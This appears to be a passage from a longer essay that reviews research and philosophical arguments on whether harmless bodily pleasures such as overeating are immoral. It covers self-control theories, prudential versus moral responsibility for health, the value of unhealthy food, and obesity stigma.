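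Fitouchi and colleagues offer a different explanation. Cooperation takes self-control because people have to give up immediate gains, for instance by repaying a loan instead of spending the money. If people think that overindulgence weakens self-control, they may condemn it because they expect it to lead to cheating later. This would explain why medieval Christians considered it gluttony to eat too eagerly, to eat before the proper time or to crave food that was too tasty, since all of these look like failures to wait even though they don't deprive anyone else of food.

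Fitouchi and Nettle (2025), in *Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control*, tested the idea in five experiments with more than 3,000 participants. According to *A new dataset*, a guide to the data from the first experiment, about 400 people read about a man called Max. Some read that he had recently become lazier and more gluttonous, and the others that he had become less so. They then answered four questions about how the change would affect his willingness to cooperate. Participants expected the indulgent Max to become more likely to cheat, and the analysis indicated that this was because they thought he would lose self-control. Two further experiments produced similar results for food, alcohol, inactivity and sex that harmed nobody else.

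The last experiment addressed the possibility that participants thought Max ate more because his character was already getting worse, and not the other way around. Participants imagined a trial in which researchers made one group consume more bodily pleasures, while a psychologically similar group did not. They still expected the first group to become less self-controlled and more likely to cheat.

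In another experiment, people thought a village would become less cooperative if it relaxed its rules on sex, food and alcohol. But they judged enforcing puritanical prohibitions even more negatively. So people who think private pleasures are socially dangerous do not necessarily want them banned.

Across the experiments, people who expected indulgence to weaken self-control and cooperation also tended to condemn harmless pleasures. Fitouchi and Nettle take this as support for their theory, but the connection could run the other way. People who already think gluttony is shameful may readily believe that gluttons also cheat. Varying how much Max ate showed what people expect of gluttons, but not that they condemn gluttons because of this expectation.

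Murray, Amaya and Jiménez-Leal, in *Purity is linked to cooperation but not necessarily through self-control*, accept that condemnation of impurity is linked to cooperation, but doubt that self-control explains the link. In one of their examples, a man confesses to sexual fantasies about his colleagues, and people may condemn him even if he has excellent self-control and never acts on the fantasies. Someone who defecates on a grave out of spite seems worse the more deliberately he does it, although deliberation is a sign of control. A man who believes in hiding his emotions may lose control and burst into tears at a grieving friend's story, but this gives his friend more reason to trust him. Murray and colleagues suggest that people are instead judging what someone cares about and respects.

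The man with the fantasies is a problem for the theory. The grave is less of a problem, because Fitouchi and colleagues set out to explain only why people condemn pleasures that humans crave, not why they condemn disgusting or bizarre acts. But Ann's critics may well be judging what she cares about. A colleague who thinks she values pastry more than her own life may despise her for it without expecting her to steal from the office.

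Becker and Bernecker (2023), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, argue that harmless pleasures can support self-regulation and foster cooperation, and *A new dataset* itself notes that there is no evidence that eating a lot makes anyone a bad cooperator. Neither point refutes a theory about what people believe, since many people may be wrong about the effects of such pleasures. But if people condemn Ann because they expect her to become untrustworthy, both points give them a reason to reconsider.

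Defenders of H can welcome the theory, because it implies that some people who condemn gluttony are applying something like H to a false belief about gluttons, rather than rejecting H. But even if the belief were true, it would not show that gluttony is immoral. Missing a night's sleep may also weaken self-control, and few people would call staying up to read a novel immoral merely because the reader might be more tempted to lie the next morning.

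### Whether these judgements show what is wrong

The philosopher William Frankena distinguished two senses of "moral", one opposed to "immoral" and the other to "non-moral". Experiments like Turiel's can show that a judgement is moral in the second sense, and not merely a view about etiquette or prudence, but they cannot show that it is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that some psychologists establish that a judgement is moral in the second sense and then write as if they had shown it to be correct.

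Surveys can show how people judge self-harm and unhealthy eating, but not whether those judgments are correct. If every participant in a large survey said that harming oneself is immoral in any country, even if an authority allows it, we would know that they sincerely held a moral view. But a survey on homosexuality in 1950 might have produced the same pattern. Likewise, if everyone called self-harm foolish rather than immoral, Kant would not have to give up his view that we have duties to ourselves.

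Yet philosophers cannot ignore what people judge, because their arguments rely on judgements about cases such as the uninvited nap and the pinch. If nearly everyone agrees about the nap after thinking it over, that is a problem for a theory that implies otherwise. The judgements in these surveys are much weaker evidence. Chakroff and colleagues paid participants sixteen cents each and did not ask them to defend their answers or consider objections.

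Knowing why people make a judgement is often more useful than knowing how many make it. If a man condemns Ann because he thinks overeaters cheat, one can ask for evidence. If he condemns her because her eating disgusts him, one can ask whether he would trust his disgust in other cases. If he condemns her because he thinks she owes herself better, neither question applies, and he and Ann will have to argue about duties to oneself.

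### Responsibility for health without blame

Governments and newspapers often tell people to "take responsibility" for their health. Brown, Maslen and Savulescu (2019) argue in *Against Moral Responsibilisation of Health* that most people have such a responsibility, but that it is prudential rather than moral.

Brown and colleagues question whether people control their habits well enough to deserve blame, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Gary Watson. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses something about her, such as her values, but she is accountable for it only if she had enough control for public blame to be fair. People eat and smoke largely out of habit, in response to cues around them, and many who try to stop fail. Poorer people are also more likely to have chronic diseases. Brown and colleagues conclude that a policy of holding people accountable would penalize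 many who aren't accountable. They mention health authorities in England that delayed non-urgent operations for smokers and obese patients until they gave up smoking or lost weight.

This argument gives little reason to protect Ann, who chose her diet after thinking about it and could probably change it. It would protect her only because officials cannot easily tell her apart from a neighbour who has tried and failed to change his diet.

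Their other argument does cover her. They argue that moral reasons can come from other people's well-being and prudential reasons from one's own, and that people's reasons to be healthy are mostly prudential. As a comparison, they describe a person who never has a successful career because she lacks focus. Her friends may regret this, but most of us don't think she has failed morally or that they are entitled to criticize her on moral grounds.

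A person who neglects her prudential responsibility may reproach herself, but others generally have no grounds to criticize her morally. How demanding the responsibility is depends on what she values. Nearly everyone has reason to avoid significant disease, but a person is sometimes better off doing something that damages her health. Ann's responsibility could therefore be quite light if her meals matter enough to her.

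The comparison with the unsuccessful career will persuade people who already separate morality from prudence. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that utilitarians and Kantians will not accept the separation, but do not reply to them directly. They also say that people have prudential responsibility "to themselves", which sounds like a duty to oneself. But they think a smoker has a prudential responsibility to try to stop even if he lacks the self-restraint to succeed, and that he is not blameworthy if he fails. Singer could say that this responsibility is simply a good reason to stop smoking.

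Brown and colleagues accept that parents may owe it to their children to stay healthy, and they do not rule out duties to oneself. But they doubt that people have a general duty not to burden the health system. They think that duties to dependants and to oneself probably require less health than prudence does, since someone can be fit enough to raise a child and still have good reason to be fitter. Even if a man owes it to his partner to give up smoking, that would not entitle a hospital to turn him away.

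The distinction matters for health campaigns. Brown and colleagues criticize a British Heart Foundation poster that listed bad breath, stained teeth and being "always broke" as symptoms, with "smoker" as the diagnosis. They prefer a National Health Service leaflet that explains the benefits and harms of cervical screening and leaves the decision to the reader. A leaflet for Ann could describe what her diet will probably do to her heart without suggesting that she should be ashamed.

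Levy (2018) argues in *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* that moral responsibility requires so much that we cannot be highly confident anyone ever has it. He also cites evidence that blaming people for unhealthy behaviour reduces public support for the policies most likely to help them. He thinks these two points together give us a powerful reason to believe, or act as if we believed, that ordinary people are not responsible for how they eat and drink.

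The evidence about public support is a reason to blame people less, but it has no bearing on whether they deserve blame. The doubt about responsibility does bear on that. But if nobody is responsible for anything, neither Ann nor the man who robs her is to blame, and we still can't separate imprudent acts from immoral ones.

### The value of unhealthy food

*The Value of Unhealthy Eating and the Ethics of Healthy Eating Policies* (2014), by Barnhill, King, Kass and Faden, argues that unhealthy eating can be valuable for individuals and groups even though it is bad for their health. Campaigns for better diets can obscure this by giving the impression that people lose nothing if they eat less cake. Ann's unhealthy Sunday lunches with her nephew may be the best part of her week, perhaps partly because she cooks what her mother cooked, but she may get almost nothing from finishing a packet of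 biscuits in front of the television.

Barnhill and colleagues use this idea to judge policies. A government can try to reduce the unhealthy eating that has little value, or make valuable food healthier without spoiling it, as when bakers quietly use less salt. Policies that take away something people value in order to improve their health are harder to justify.

Whether Ann is imprudent also depends on how much her lunches are worth to her. Her doctor can tell her how many years she is likely to lose, but not what the lunches are worth to her, so her cholesterol level alone isn't enough to judge her imprudent.

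In a conference paper, Barnhill and colleagues also argue that informed, voluntary choice is not a suitable ideal for food. They think it is often less useful to ask whether people have really chosen to eat badly than to ask what the food is worth to them. This is a difficulty for C, which relies heavily on valid consent. A man who absent-mindedly eats his grandmother's dumplings has not weighed the risks, but it would be odd to think him morally worse than someone who read the label first. A defender of C can reply that C only leaves open whether he acted immorally.

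### Fatness and "healthism"

The philosopher Kate Manne (2024) rejects the idea that people have a moral obligation not to be fat. In *People Who Moralize Fatness—But Not Other ‘Risky’ Behaviors—Are Telling On Themselves*, an excerpt from her book *Unshrinking*, she argues that people have little control over their size, which depends largely on genes, illness, medication and the food available to them. If most fat people could not be thin, they can hardly have a duty to be thin.

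Manne then imagines someone who could have been thinner but "lives to eat" and runs some risk to her health as a result. People who climb Mount Everest, race cars, jump off cliffs with a parachute or tan also risk their lives for pleasure. We rarely condemn them if they take reasonable precautions and do not endanger anyone else, and we expect hospitals to treat them if things go wrong. Manne asks what makes the eater different. She suspects that her opponents often have no reason beyond picturing the climber as lean and muscular.

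Manne's comparison is a good challenge to people who admire climbers and despise unhealthy eaters. They could say that climbing requires courage and skill, but that would not explain why they do not condemn sunbathers either. Someone who believes in a duty of self-care could consistently accept the comparison and say that reckless climbers act immorally too, though he would then have to blame many more people. Manne's argument shows that people apply their standards unevenly, but it leaves open whether they should be more lenient with eaters or stricter with climbers.

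Critics use "healthism" to mean treating health as a supreme moral value. Manne agrees that people have no general duty to be healthy, but she doubts that most of those who moralize about fatness really think health comes first. They mostly raise it about fatness, smoking and drugs, which already carry a stigma. She concludes that healthism is more a weapon people use selectively than a general mistake. If she is right, telling these people that pleasure and friendship also matter would not change their minds, because their moralizing did not start from a belief about health.

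She thinks smoking differs from fatness because it endangers other people through second-hand smoke, its risks are greater and better established, and people can give up cigarettes altogether but not food. Even so, she doubts that anyone should shame smokers.

Manne told Michigan Public (2024) that her book was not meant to settle whether fatness is unhealthy, though it disputes some common beliefs about weight. A reviewer in UnHerd (2024) had felt the shame Manne describes, but disagreed that there is no legitimate reason to worry about people's bodies. These points are compatible, because one can worry about someone without blaming her, as when a woman worries about her sister's heart but doesn't think her sister is immoral.

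### Moral disapproval and stigma

In *Moral Foundations and Obesity* (2025), Catena-Fernández and Magallares studied how moral disapproval of obesity relates to dislike of obese people. They surveyed 251 psychology students, with an average age of 40, at a Spanish distance-learning university. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated their agreement with five statements, including "obesity is a moral failing" and "thinness is a moral virtue". The average rating was only 1.3, so most participants rejected such views.

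Those who agreed more, however, tended to dislike obese people more, with a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Moral disapproval also correlated with the belief that fat people lack willpower (0.63) and with support for making obese people pay for two aeroplane seats and higher health insurance premiums (0.44). It hardly correlated with participants' own body mass index.

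A correlation does not show which attitude comes first. People may dislike fat people because they think obesity is immoral, or call it immoral to justify a dislike they already had. Catena-Fernández and Magallares also ran an experiment emphasizing the social benefits of either purity or care for others. They report that emphasizing purity may increase both moral disapproval and stigma. This suggests that moral ideas can affect how people see obesity, but it does not show that disapproval causes the dislike.

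Some of the measures can also be interpreted in more than one way. A person might support higher premiums because she thinks everyone should pay the costs they impose, and she might say the same about skiers. Another of the five statements is that gaining too much weight is disrespectful to one's body. Someone who believes in duties of self-respect could agree with that and still treat fat people kindly.

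Stigma is a serious reason to be careful when talking about weight. Catena-Fernández and Magallares cite research that connects it with physiological stress and disordered eating, so a campaign that shames people for their own good may make them less healthy. Anyone who thinks Ann is doing wrong should also avoid judging people by their size. Ann may be thin, and her critic knows what she eats and that she understands the risk, but he knows neither of these things about a fat stranger.
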